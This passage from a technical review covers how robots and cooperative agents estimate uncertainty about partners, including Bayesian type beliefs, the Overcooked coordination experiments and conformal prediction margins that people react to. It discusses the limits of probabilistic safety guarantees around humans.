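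The second failure is that disagreement can vanish while the robot still has little information about its partner. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of two identical-looking machines. Type A yields with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. A value function that receives only the current situation learns the average probability of 0.55, which implies a saving of 8.75 seconds. After 10,000 encounters each, five such value functions would differ by only about 0.1 seconds. The true saving is 15 seconds with type A and 2.5 with type B, so the estimate is always wrong by 6.25 seconds. By the law of total variance, about a quarter of the variance in whether the machine yields comes from its type. The robot could reduce this part by watching the machine in front of it, but the ensemble's disagreement does not show that.

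Some methods use uncertainty only during training. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) estimates uncertainty from five passes through a driving network, each with random parts switched off, and turns the result into a training reward. This reward may make the agents better drivers, but they don't compute uncertainty once trained, so they provide no warning about unfamiliar road users.

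### A belief over partner types

The robot can instead explicitly represent what it doesn't know about the partner. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses one such method.

1. Write down a set of types. Each type is a program that takes the history of the interaction and gives a probability for each action the partner might take next.
2. Give each type a prior probability.
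3. After each observed action, multiply each type's probability by the probability it gave to that action. Then rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected reward, averaging over the types according to the current belief.

Suppose the robot uses types A and B with even priors and meets a machine that refuses every time. Each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5.

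| Refusals in a row | Belief in B | Predicted chance of yielding next | Chance of such a run if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.999996 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 13 | over 0.9999999 | 0.30 | 0.0097 |

After ten refusals, the robot is almost certain that it faces type B. The epistemic term from the entropy formula, with types in place of parameters, is below 0.0001 bits. But this machine is neither type. Its sensors do not detect the robot, so it never yields. The robot still predicts a 30% chance of yielding and expects to save 2.5 seconds by advancing. It therefore advances and loses 5 seconds every time, and further refusals only make it more confident that the machine is type B.

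The belief is correct as a comparison between A and B, because B explains the refusals far better. Restricting the comparison to a fixed list is common. For example, *RecBayes* (2025) describes an agent that identifies its team and task from a set of known combinations.

If the engineers had included a third type that never yields, with a prior of only 1%, the robot's belief in it would reach 42% after ten refusals and 96% after twenty. By the tenth refusal, the predicted chance of yielding would be 17%, and the robot would stop advancing. This only works if the engineers think of the type in advance. They should also give the type a small positive probability of yielding, since otherwise a single yield would rule it out for good.

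The method is also slow to respond to a partner that changes. If the machine were type B and a software update turned it into type A after ten refusals, it would have to yield 13 times in a row before the robot's estimate favoured A. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) addresses this by including in each update the possibility that the partner's skill has changed. With a 5% chance of a switch between encounters, three yields in a row would be enough. However, the robot can then never be as sure of a partner that does not change.

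Albrecht and colleagues also found that the choice of prior can significantly affect an agent's long-run reward. One possible reason is that the robot's beliefs affect which evidence it collects. A robot that starts nearly certain that machines will refuse to yield will always wait, so it never finds out whether they would.

### Checking predictions against behaviour

The last column of the table shows that a type is missing. If the machine were type B, ten refusals in a row would happen only 2.8% of the time, and thirteen less than 1% of the time. This calculation tests whether B's predictions fit what the machine did, without comparing B with A.

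*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) generalises this check to behaviour that may depend on the whole history. The agent records the partner's actions and uses the hypothesis to simulate what the partner might have done instead. It then scores the real and simulated sequences using the hypothesis's probabilities, and rejects the hypothesis if the real score is too unusual compared with the simulated ones. One of the scores divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action, and averages the results. Under type B, a refusal scores 1 and a yield scores 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, so a real type B machine would average about 0.83. The machine that never yields averages 1, which counts as evidence against type B because the test considers deviations in both directions.

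Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half of them with a wrong hypothesis. With a rejection threshold of 1%, the test was right nearly 100% of the time for most choices of score. A score that compared only the overall frequency of each action did badly, because different behaviours had the same frequencies in the long run. The test often missed wrong hypotheses about partners that adapted to the agent's actions, because it uses only behaviour that the agent's own actions happen to bring out. For example, if the cleaning machine yields when it hears a chime, a robot that never sounds its chime cannot discover this. Choosing actions at random improved the results, but a robot in a hospital has limited freedom to experiment.

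*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) provides related evidence from social dilemmas, which are games that tempt each player not to cooperate. In these games, noise sometimes changed the players' intended moves. An agent gained the full benefit of cooperation only if it both represented the opponent's policy as a hidden variable and valued actions that would reveal this policy. It did not improve with the hidden variable alone, and it improved only gradually with information-seeking alone. *EpiAgent* (2026) applies the same predictive test to language-model agents, judging a guess about another agent's private information by how well the guess predicts that agent's behaviour.

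When a system rejects a hypothesis, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it construct an alternative or fall back on a default plan, such as the action with the best worst-case result. The robot's default plan would be to wait until the machine has passed. Engineers also need to decide how often to run the test, because testing after every encounter at a 1% threshold produces false alarms in more than 1% of partnerships.

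### Ensembles of partner models

When nobody can list the possible types of partner, engineers can learn models of partners from records. They train several models to predict the partner's next action, each with a different initialization or data sample, and several others to predict what will happen in the corridor given the robot's and partner's actions. If the corridor models agree but the partner models put the probability that the partner yields at 0.9 and 0.2, the robot should watch the partner for longer. If only the corridor models disagree, it should learn more about the corridor.

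*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an ensemble to predict how a game responds to actions, and measures uncertainty by the range of its predictions. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) combines several imagined policies for an opponent in a weighted mixture. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) bounds the difference between an agent's real reward and its reward in simulation. The bound adds an error term for the model of the world to one for each opponent model, and part of it grows with the number of simulated steps. Modeling the world and each opponent separately therefore helps to locate an error, but long simulations with many partners can still be very inaccurate.

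Modeling partners takes computing time and data about them, which are often scarce. Models trained on the same records also share the same gaps. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared models of human players with the real players in three layouts of a cooking game, using measures such as each player's share of the deliveries. The models did not cover the full range of human play.

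### Training with varied partners

A third approach prepares the agent for many partners instead of estimating who the partner is. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on habits that no one else shares. Fictitious co-play trains several such agents from different starting points and saves copies at different stages, so the collection includes beginners and experts. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all of them. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) also describes CoMeDi, a method that builds a varied collection by favouring agents that do badly with one another, with a safeguard against deliberate sabotage.

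Engineers can measure the variety of such a population by applying the entropy formula to partners instead of plausible models. For equal numbers of types A and B, the entropy of the average policy is 0.99 bits and the average entropy of the two policies is 0.80 bits. The difference of 0.19 bits is how much the robot would learn about the partner's next action from knowing its type. This difference measures variety only among the training partners, so it would be the same even if the hospital were full of machines that never yield.

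The proportions of the partners matter too. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent against the least favourable mixture of partners instead of assuming a particular one. In cooking tasks, these agents were more robust than agents trained by self-play or by two other methods. Such protection can worsen performance with other partners. If the possible partners included a machine that never yields, a robot that met each machine only once would always wait, and would lose an average of 15 seconds with every type A machine.

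Training against a population also takes a lot of computation, and the trained policy may handle unfamiliar partners well without producing any probabilities for a person or another program to inspect.

### The Overcooked experiments of 2019

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, showed how badly self-trained agents can do with other partners. They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen with one of five layouts. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points.

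The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each layout and divided them into two sets. They trained a model to imitate human play on one set and a second imitator, the "proxy human", on the other to serve as a test partner. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other agents, and agents trained with the first human model.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even a simple imitator. Agents trained with the human model did much better with the proxy. A planning program also did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with the first human model and played with the proxy. A wrong model of a partner can therefore hurt performance even when the model and the partner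 were built from the same kind of data.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The kind of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the agents trained with the human model did better than both alternatives. They earned more reward in three layouts and about as much as the best alternative in the other two. In one layout, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they played as if everyone would walk around the kitchen in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

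The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around an agent's habits, which the proxy human could not do. They also did not rule out that the human model helped mainly by exposing the agent to more varied situations, though they thought this unlikely.

### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits?

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this explanation. They trained ten agents separately and paired them with one another, a test called cross-play. In a second experiment, they repeatedly collected situations from games between different agents and used them as starting points for training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the agents could not develop shared habits. The table gives the average scores.

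| Layout | Standard: with itself | Standard: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting points raised the score with others from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and more than doubled it in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible habits, and that the game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The evidence for the first claim is good, but in both layouts the score with others was still about a quarter below the agents' own score, and the partners were other programs, not people.

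This distinction matters for uncertainty estimates because an ensemble may detect an unfamiliar arrangement of plates and onions, which is visible in the agent's inputs, but two cooks with incompatible habits can fail even in a kitchen that looks familiar. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) makes the related criticism that the original layouts allow only one recipe, so an agent has to work out where its partner will go but never what its partner is cooking.

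Gessler and colleagues therefore designed new layouts, such as one where only one cook can see the recipe. In a simple layout where the cooks must develop a way to signal during the game, self-play agents scored 145 with themselves but −81 with others, because they delivered wrong dishes. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored only 35 with themselves and 6 with others. Varied starting points helped in some of the new layouts, but no method closed the gap between the two scores.

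### Results with unseen partners in 2026

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many layouts. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined this with varied partners. They trained six partner agents in computer-generated kitchens, kept copies from early, middle and late training, and trained a new agent with all of these copies. Each stage took about a day on a cluster of high-end processors. In a simpler game with two possible meeting points, an agent trained with both kinds of variety earned about twice as much as one trained only on varied environments when both the partner and the environment were unfamiliar.

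Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play two of the original Overcooked layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, with six kinds of agent in random order. Gessler and colleagues had found the largest gaps in these two layouts. The new agent earned significantly more than the other five, although it had never trained on either layout, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The result is therefore good evidence about playing with unfamiliar people in those layouts, but little evidence about tasks with hidden information.

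Two other experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents trained with varied, imperfect partners. These agents scored higher and collided less often per delivery than the alternatives. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compared versions of one agent and found that predicting the human partner's behaviour raised the average reward in all five original layouts, though not every difference was statistically significant.

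Agents still struggle with partners that lack necessary skills. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with a partner that fills the pots but never starts them or serves. The self-play agent fetched an average of 22 dishes per game but served no soup, because neither cook started a pot. An agent trained by fictitious co-play also served none. An agent trained by the paper's own method, which uses a more varied population, served 0.72 soups per game, compared with 8.14 when the partner also started the pots. As with the machine that never yields, the agents had no adequate response to a partner outside their experience.

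Zhang and colleagues' agent does learn something about its partner. During training, it must also predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. But Zhang and colleagues have not yet separated information about the partner from information about the kitchen, so a wrong prediction could come from ignorance of either, as could disagreement in a value ensemble.

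These studies judge agents mainly by reward, collisions and survey ratings. An agent can do well on all three and still be badly calibrated about a new partner. To check a forecast that a new partner will yield 80% of the time, engineers need to hold out whole partners from training, not just some encounters with each, because a thousand encounters with ten partners give only ten examples of how a partner may behave. Conformal prediction sets would also need this check, and they would have to allow for partners that react to them.

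## Calibrating predictions of agents that react to the system

Split conformal prediction can give a robot a safety margin as well as a description of its uncertainty. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard method, which follows a 2023 paper by Lindemann and colleagues. For the delivery robot, the method works as follows.

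1. Predict the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, with one position per time step.
2. In each calibration run, find the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any step.
3. Sort these largest errors and take their conformal quantile, say 0.8 metres for a target of 90%.
4. Choose the cheapest path that stays at least 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 metres from the predicted position at every step, where 0.5 metres is the smallest acceptable distance from a person.

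As long as the pedestrian stays within 0.8 metres of the predicted position, a robot that is 1.3 metres from that position is at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, the pedestrian stays that close to the prediction throughout at least 90% of them.

Binny and Dixit calculate a separate radius for each prediction horizon, so the robot can pass closer to a person's predicted position 0.1 seconds ahead than to their predicted position one second ahead. The 90% coverage then applies to each horizon separately, so the share of runs without a miss at any horizon can be lower than 90%.

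The method also needs a path that satisfies the constraint. On a pavement two metres wide, the robot may be unable to stay 1.3 metres from the predicted position, and then it has to wait.

### Why the margin changes the data

Adding the margin changes the robot's behaviour, and people react to the change. This causes endogenous distribution shift, and each recalibration can cause a further shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car at a crossing, where data on how pedestrians behave in front of a slow car no longer apply once the car accelerates.

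The same circularity occurs outside robotics. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may fill it. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues developed a framework called performative prediction to study how predictive models influence the outcomes they predict. Binny and Dixit adapt it to motion planning. They look for a stable point, in this case a radius that, when used, produces data that yield the same radius.

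Suppose when the robot uses a radius of r metres, it needs a radius of 1 + 0.4r metres. People respond to wider detours in more varied ways, so each extra metre of radius adds 0.4 metres to the errors. The engineers start with no margin, then repeatedly reset the radius to the value needed in the latest data. The table compares this with a stronger reaction, where the needed radius is 1 + 1.2r metres.

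| Recalibration | Radius in use (0.4) | Radius needed (0.4) | Radius in use (1.2) | Radius needed (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.56 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.624 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 1.624 | 1.650 | 5.37 | 7.44 |

With the weaker reaction, the radius approaches 1.667 metres, the solution of r = 1 + 0.4r. Each recalibration reduces the remaining distance to this value by 60%. With the stronger reaction, the radius grows without limit, because whatever radius is in use, a larger one is needed.

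Even with the weaker reaction, the radius in use is too small at every step before the limit. Starting from a large radius would avoid this. From 3 metres, the sequence is 2.2, 1.88 and 1.752, and each radius is larger than the robot needs. This works only because a smaller radius makes people more predictable in this example. If closer passes startled people, shrinking the radius could make it too small.

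### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit turn repeated recalibration into an algorithm and give a condition under which it converges. Their ego agent uses model predictive control, meaning it plans a short path, carries out the first step and then plans again.

1. Start with a radius of zero at every horizon.
2. Run the system with the current radii and record a batch of interactions.
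3. At each horizon, take the largest error from each run and compute the conformal quantile q̂.
4. Replace the old radius q with (1 − γ)q + γq̂, where γ is between 0 and 1. A smaller γ makes the change more gradual.
5. Repeat until the radii change by less than a set amount.

In the proof, each round has two steps. Calibration turns a distribution of trajectories into a radius, and deployment turns the radius into a new distribution. Binny and Dixit assume that both steps are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. They measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the trajectories must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the product of the two constants is below 1, each round brings any two starting distributions closer together. By Banach's fixed-point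 theorem, the process then converges to a single stable distribution. The factors of 0.4 and 1.2 in the example above correspond to this product.

The assumption about calibration is stronger than it looks, because a small change in the errors can change the quantile a lot. Suppose the largest error is 0.5 metres in 91% of runs and 2 metres in the other 9%, so the 90% quantile is 0.5 metres. If the split changes to 89% and 11%, the quantile jumps to 2 metres, although the errors change by only 0.03 metres on average. The Lipschitz constant would therefore have to be at least 50. Binny and Dixit argue that the constant is at most 1 under mild conditions, but those conditions must exclude cases like this one. Such cases could arise wherever most people wait and a few step out.

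The assumption about deployment can also fail. Binny and Dixit justify it for planners whose best path changes smoothly with the radius, but a slightly larger radius can make a robot switch from passing a pedestrian on the left to passing on the right.

Smoothing helps only when the instability comes from overshooting. Near a stable point, let s be the change in the needed radius for each metre added to the radius in use. Each round multiplies the radius's distance from the stable point by 1 − γ + γs. If s is −1.2, plain recalibration (γ = 1) overshoots further each time, but with γ = 0.5 the multiplier is −0.1 and the radius settles quickly. If s is 1.2, the multiplier at γ = 0.5 is 1.1, and it stays above 1 for every positive γ, so smoothing can't make the radius settle.

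### Results with simulated vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested the algorithm on simulated vehicles that started around a circle and had to reach points roughly opposite their starting positions. Only the ego vehicle used conformal margins in the two-vehicle tests, but all the vehicles did in the three-vehicle tests. A run counted as a success if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided. Single calibration used 1,000 runs at once, while repeated calibration used four batches of 250. The table gives results from the test runs. A miss means a vehicle's actual position was outside its prediction set.

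| Method | Success, two vehicles | Misses (target: at most 15%) | Success, three vehicles | Misses (target: at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | – | 24.5% | – |
| Single calibration | 90.5% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retrained predictor | 97.0% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, single calibration produced margins that were much too wide and sometimes caused a deadlock. With three, its prediction sets missed the true position four times as often as intended. Ignoring reactions can therefore make a system either too cautious or not cautious enough.

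The paper reports a gain in success rate of up to 9.6%, which matches the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0% with three vehicles (8.5 percentage points). The gain required retraining the predictor in each round. Without retraining, repeated calibration reduced misses from 40.4% to 11.0% but did not raise the success rate above that of single calibration. The argument for the first Lipschitz assumption applies to a fixed way of scoring errors, so it does not directly cover the retrained version, which worked best.

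Binny and Dixit also report that the radii for three vehicles began to change again when they ran the algorithm past its stopping point without retraining. The success rate in the four rounds was 87.5%, 89.5%, 81.0% and 87.5%. They describe the point where the radii had settled as unstable. A small change between two rounds can therefore mean that the radius is passing through a turning point, so engineers should run a few more rounds before they trust the radius.

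Collisions also occurred in the intermediate rounds. With two vehicles and no retraining, 42.5% of runs ended in a collision in the initial round, which had no margin, followed by 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5% in the next four. The first radius was so wide that the data collected with it led to a much smaller one, which proved too small. Collisions in simulation hurt no one, but a robot on a pavement would have gone through these rounds among real people.

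Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the safety guarantee of a similar iterative method by Huang and colleagues (2025) applies only after convergence, which may never happen. They do not discuss Binny and Dixit's paper, but the objection also applies to it, since its guarantee covers the stable distribution and not the rounds before it is reached.

### Adding a margin for each policy change

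Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead aim for safety in every round, or episode. Before they adopt a new plan, they bound how far it could move the other agents' paths, and add this distance to the radius. They borrow the idea from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which widens a prediction set to cover any disturbance up to a given size. Here the disturbance is the other agents' reaction to the new plan.

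Let π be the robot's current sequence of controls and π′ the next one. The method needs a reaction bound β such that

(largest change in the pedestrian's position) ≤ β × (largest change in the robot's controls)

where both maxima run over the time steps of an episode. The bound compares the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under both plans. A new plan can then increase the largest prediction error by at most β‖π′ − π‖, where the bars stand for the largest change in controls. The new radius must be at least the latest quantile q plus this amount.

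This requirement is itself circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. The implicit version of the algorithm tries different radii, computes the plan for each and looks for the smallest radius that satisfies the requirement. The explicit version assumes that the plan changes by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. The product κ = βL then limits how much the needed radius can change for each metre of change in the radius in use. If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies the resulting inequality is

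r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r

where r is the radius in use. One episode goes as follows.

1. Run the current plan n times and record the largest error in each run.
2. Take a quantile slightly above the target level, to allow for chance in the sample.
3. Compute the new radius from the formula or by search.
4. Find the best plan for that radius and install it.

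In the example where the needed radius is 1 + 0.4r, a robot that uses a radius of 1 metre measures a needed radius of 1.4 metres. Plain recalibration would set the radius to 1.4 metres, but the robot would then need 1.56 metres. With κ = 0.4, the formula gives (1.4 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1.667 metres, which is the radius the robot needs once people have reacted.

The formula also covers people who are startled when the robot passes closer. Suppose the needed radius is 2.33 − 0.4r metres when the robot uses radius r, and the robot starts at 3 metres. It then measures a needed radius of 1.13 metres. Plain recalibration would set the radius to 1.13 metres, but the needed radius would then rise to 1.88. The formula gives (1.13 + 0.4 × 3)/1.4 = 1.66 metres, which is again exactly enough. Because it allows for the worst reaction consistent with κ, it is too cautious when people react less or in a helpful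 direction.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The method guarantees, with at least 95% probability over the calibration runs, that at least 90% of runs under the next plan are safe. With 1,000 calibration runs, it uses the 939th smallest error, whereas the usual conformal rule would use the 901st.

The 95% confidence level applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 100%, so engineers who want 95% confidence in all 20 would need to set the failure probability at 0.25% per episode.

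Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the first radius is safe and suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the robot could use. They also assume that both agents' movements are Lipschitz continuous, and they require every new radius to leave the robot a feasible plan. The safety guarantee does not require the radii to converge. The convergence proof requires κ to be below 1/3. Even then, if sampling error can shift each measured quantile by up to C, the radius may stay up to C/(1 − 3κ) from the stable value. With κ = 0.3, an error of 5 centimetres in each quantile could leave the radius half a metre off.

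The continuity assumption is hard to meet when people make yes-or-no decisions. A pedestrian who crosses if the gap in traffic is at least three seconds will wait at 2.99 seconds and cross at 3.01. Near that threshold, a tiny change in a car's speed moves the person by several metres, which is more than any moderate β allows. Binny and Dixit's assumption about deployment is easier to meet in this respect, because it concerns the whole distribution. If different people need different gaps, a small change in speed alters the decisions of only a few of them.

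The plan is also open-loop, meaning the robot fixes its controls before the episode and does not adjust them to the pedestrian. Binny and Dixit's vehicles, by contrast, replan every 0.1 seconds. A robot that responds to people can avoid many collisions that a fixed plan would not, but its controls depend on the pedestrian's movements, so the bound above does not directly apply.

### Results with a pedestrian and quadcopters

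Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, deliberately using a predictor that ignored this reaction. They set a coverage target of 90% and ran 1,000 simulations per episode. Under both versions of the method, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. Recalibration without the extra margin covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early episodes, but coverage recovered once the radius settled. Methods that never updated their calibration data kept a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to almost zero.

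These prediction failures are not necessarily collisions. The simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, so many of the mispredicted paths may have been harmless. A pedestrian who stepped towards the car would be a harder test.

In the second simulation, an ego quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 runs per episode and κ = 0.6. The radius began at 8 metres. The first quantile was about 1.31 metres, so the formula reduced the radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, it was about 1.02 metres. The ego quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

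No method in this simulation caused a collision, even those without the extra margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similar aircraft, so changes in the ego aircraft's plan had little effect on them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce an overly wide margin, but not that it prevents accidents. κ was also above 1/3 in this experiment, so the convergence proof does not explain why the radius settled.

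The researchers computed a quantile for each of the five other aircraft and used the largest. With this method, a radius that covers each aircraft in 90% of runs could cover all five in only 50%, if the misses occurred in different runs. Engineers can avoid this by taking the largest error across all agents in each run, then computing the quantile of those errors.

### Teams of robots with known controllers

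*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of cooperating robots that have no central computer. Errors within a team depend on one another, so the method treats a whole mission as one case. The user decides how many robots may exceed their margin. If one of five may do so, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five errors, and the mission meets its requirement when this score is within the margin.

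Robots of the same class, such as ground vehicles or drones, share a margin. They exchange messages with their neighbours to find the quantile of the mission scores. The computation may have to stop before the result is exact, so a final step ensures that the result is not too low. The robots then choose new margins that are at least as large as the quantile plus an allowance for the change in margins. If the permitted range contains no such margins, they return to a conservative set of margins that the engineers must already know to be safe.

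In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together. Each class had a margin meant to cover the difference between the force a drone commanded and the force it produced. A class with a larger margin received less of the load, which changed its errors, so the margins affected the errors they were meant to cover even with no people involved. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins were 0.159 newtons for light drones and 1.481 newtons for heavy ones. They covered 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, respectively, against a target of 90%. Using margins reduced the average of the largest height errors from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres but raised the typical error slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 centimetres.

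Cherenson and Panagou calculated the reaction bounds from the drones' known control rules and the known limits on the disturbances. A change of 1 newton in the margins could shift the mission score by at most 0.106 newtons for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones. They then repeated simulated missions with the same random disturbances but different margins, and every measured reaction was below the bound. Neither the calculation nor the test can be done this way for pedestrians, because nobody has their control rules or can repeat an encounter with the same person in the same state of mind.

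### Why very small risks are out of reach

All of these experiments aim for prediction sets that are right in 85% or 90% of cases. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) argues that road vehicles need a far lower risk of failure, and that learned models of human behaviour cannot support guarantees that strong. Cheng and colleagues found no earlier work on guaranteed safety around people that considered a failure probability below 0.001. At that probability for every ten seconds of driving, a safety violation would occur about every three hours. They estimate from US accident data that human drivers stay below 10⁻⁷, and propose a target of 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving.

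Cheng and colleagues tested the models on highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They deliberately made the task easy. Every test case had close matches in the training data, with similar surroundings and nearly the same first two seconds of driving. The models also received the lane each car would end up in. They had to be right for only two seconds at a time, because a real vehicle would then replan.

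A Gaussian model, which assumes that deviations follow a bell curve, was reasonably accurate for risks of 1% or more. For smaller risks, it often underestimated the frequency of unusual paths by orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two to four bell curves did not help. In rare cases, a driver swerved into the next lane, which is almost impossible under a bell curve fitted to ordinary driving. Widening the Gaussian region to a nominal risk of about 10⁻⁷ made it extend into neighbouring lanes, which would have made it hard for other cars to drive alongside.

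Quantile regression, which estimates the boundary directly without assuming a bell curve, did better for risks above 10% but failed quickly below that. The data it needed grew in proportion to one over the risk. If this trend continued to a risk of 10⁻⁸, it would need trillions of kilometres of driving, compared with the roughly 5 trillion that all US cars and trucks drove in 2018. A mathematical lower bound on the data needed to learn such a boundary also grows at least as fast as one over the risk.

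Conformal prediction has the same limit. At a risk of 10⁻⁸, the rank rule requires at least 99,999,999 calibration runs for a finite radius. The iterative methods would need a new batch at least this large after every change of plan, and people might well change their habits before the engineers finished collecting it.

The projection to 10⁻⁸ goes far beyond the risks the recordings can test, and a path outside the predicted region does not necessarily lead to a crash, since either driver may still brake. Newer predictors may be more accurate on ordinary driving, but that does not supply examples of the rare events that concern Cheng and colleagues. Their test also left out reactions to an automated vehicle, which are another source of error.

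Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Cheng and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for sensors but not for predictions of people. When a driver does something unprecedented, every model trained on ordinary driving is likely to be wrong at the same time.

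### Behavioural contracts

Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing part of the probability model with rules that people can be expected to follow, called assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what an agent must do as long as others meet their own obligations. For example, a driver who has signalled that a merging car may go first must not then speed up and hit it, provided that the merging car has not misled the driver. Learned models would still predict ordinary behaviour within the contracts' limits.

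For the delivery robot, a contract might be that a person who stops and waves it on will not step in front of it during the next second. This contract excludes many possible paths without any data on rare events. If it fails, the engineers know which assumption was wrong.

Cheng and colleagues propose contracts as a research direction but do not test them. The main weakness of contracts is that people break them. If one person in 10,000 waves the robot on and then steps out anyway, a proof that relies on the contract cannot support a claimed risk of 10⁻⁸. To show that breaches are rare enough, engineers would need the same enormous amount of data. Contracts seem most useful when the robot can also survive a breach, for example by moving slowly enough to stop.

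### Can anyone know how strongly people react?

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' guarantee depends on an accurate value of β or κ, and neither is known in advance for people. They derive β from the Lipschitz constants of the agents' movements, but acknowledge that this value grows exponentially with the number of time steps and can be far too cautious. For their simulated pedestrian, with distances in metres and assuming that the car never comes closer than 0.8 metres, the formula gives a β of about 190 over the 50 steps. A change of 0.1 metres per second in the car's speed would then require an extra margin of 19 metres.

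Alternatively, they suggest estimating the constants from data by trying a grid of radii and taking the steepest change between any two. Under certain conditions, this estimate is an upper bound with a known probability, and the probability that it is too low is subtracted from the confidence in the guarantee. If the original confidence was 95% and the estimate could be too low 5% of the time, 90% remains. But the procedure requires measuring how the same pedestrian's path changes from one plan to another, which is possible in a simulator that replays the same random numbers but not with a real person, who walks past only once.

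Engineers can still measure reactions across a population. They could randomly assign a radius of 1.0 or 1.4 metres to each encounter and compare the quantiles. If the quantile rose from 1.40 metres with the smaller radius to 1.56 metres with the larger one, the reaction would be 0.4 metres per metre of added radius. This measurement would be enough for the guarantee if the quantile never changed faster than that, because coverage depends on the quantile and not on any one person's path. However, the experiment doesn't measure reactions to radii that nobody tried, and random assignment exposes some people to a radius that may be too small.

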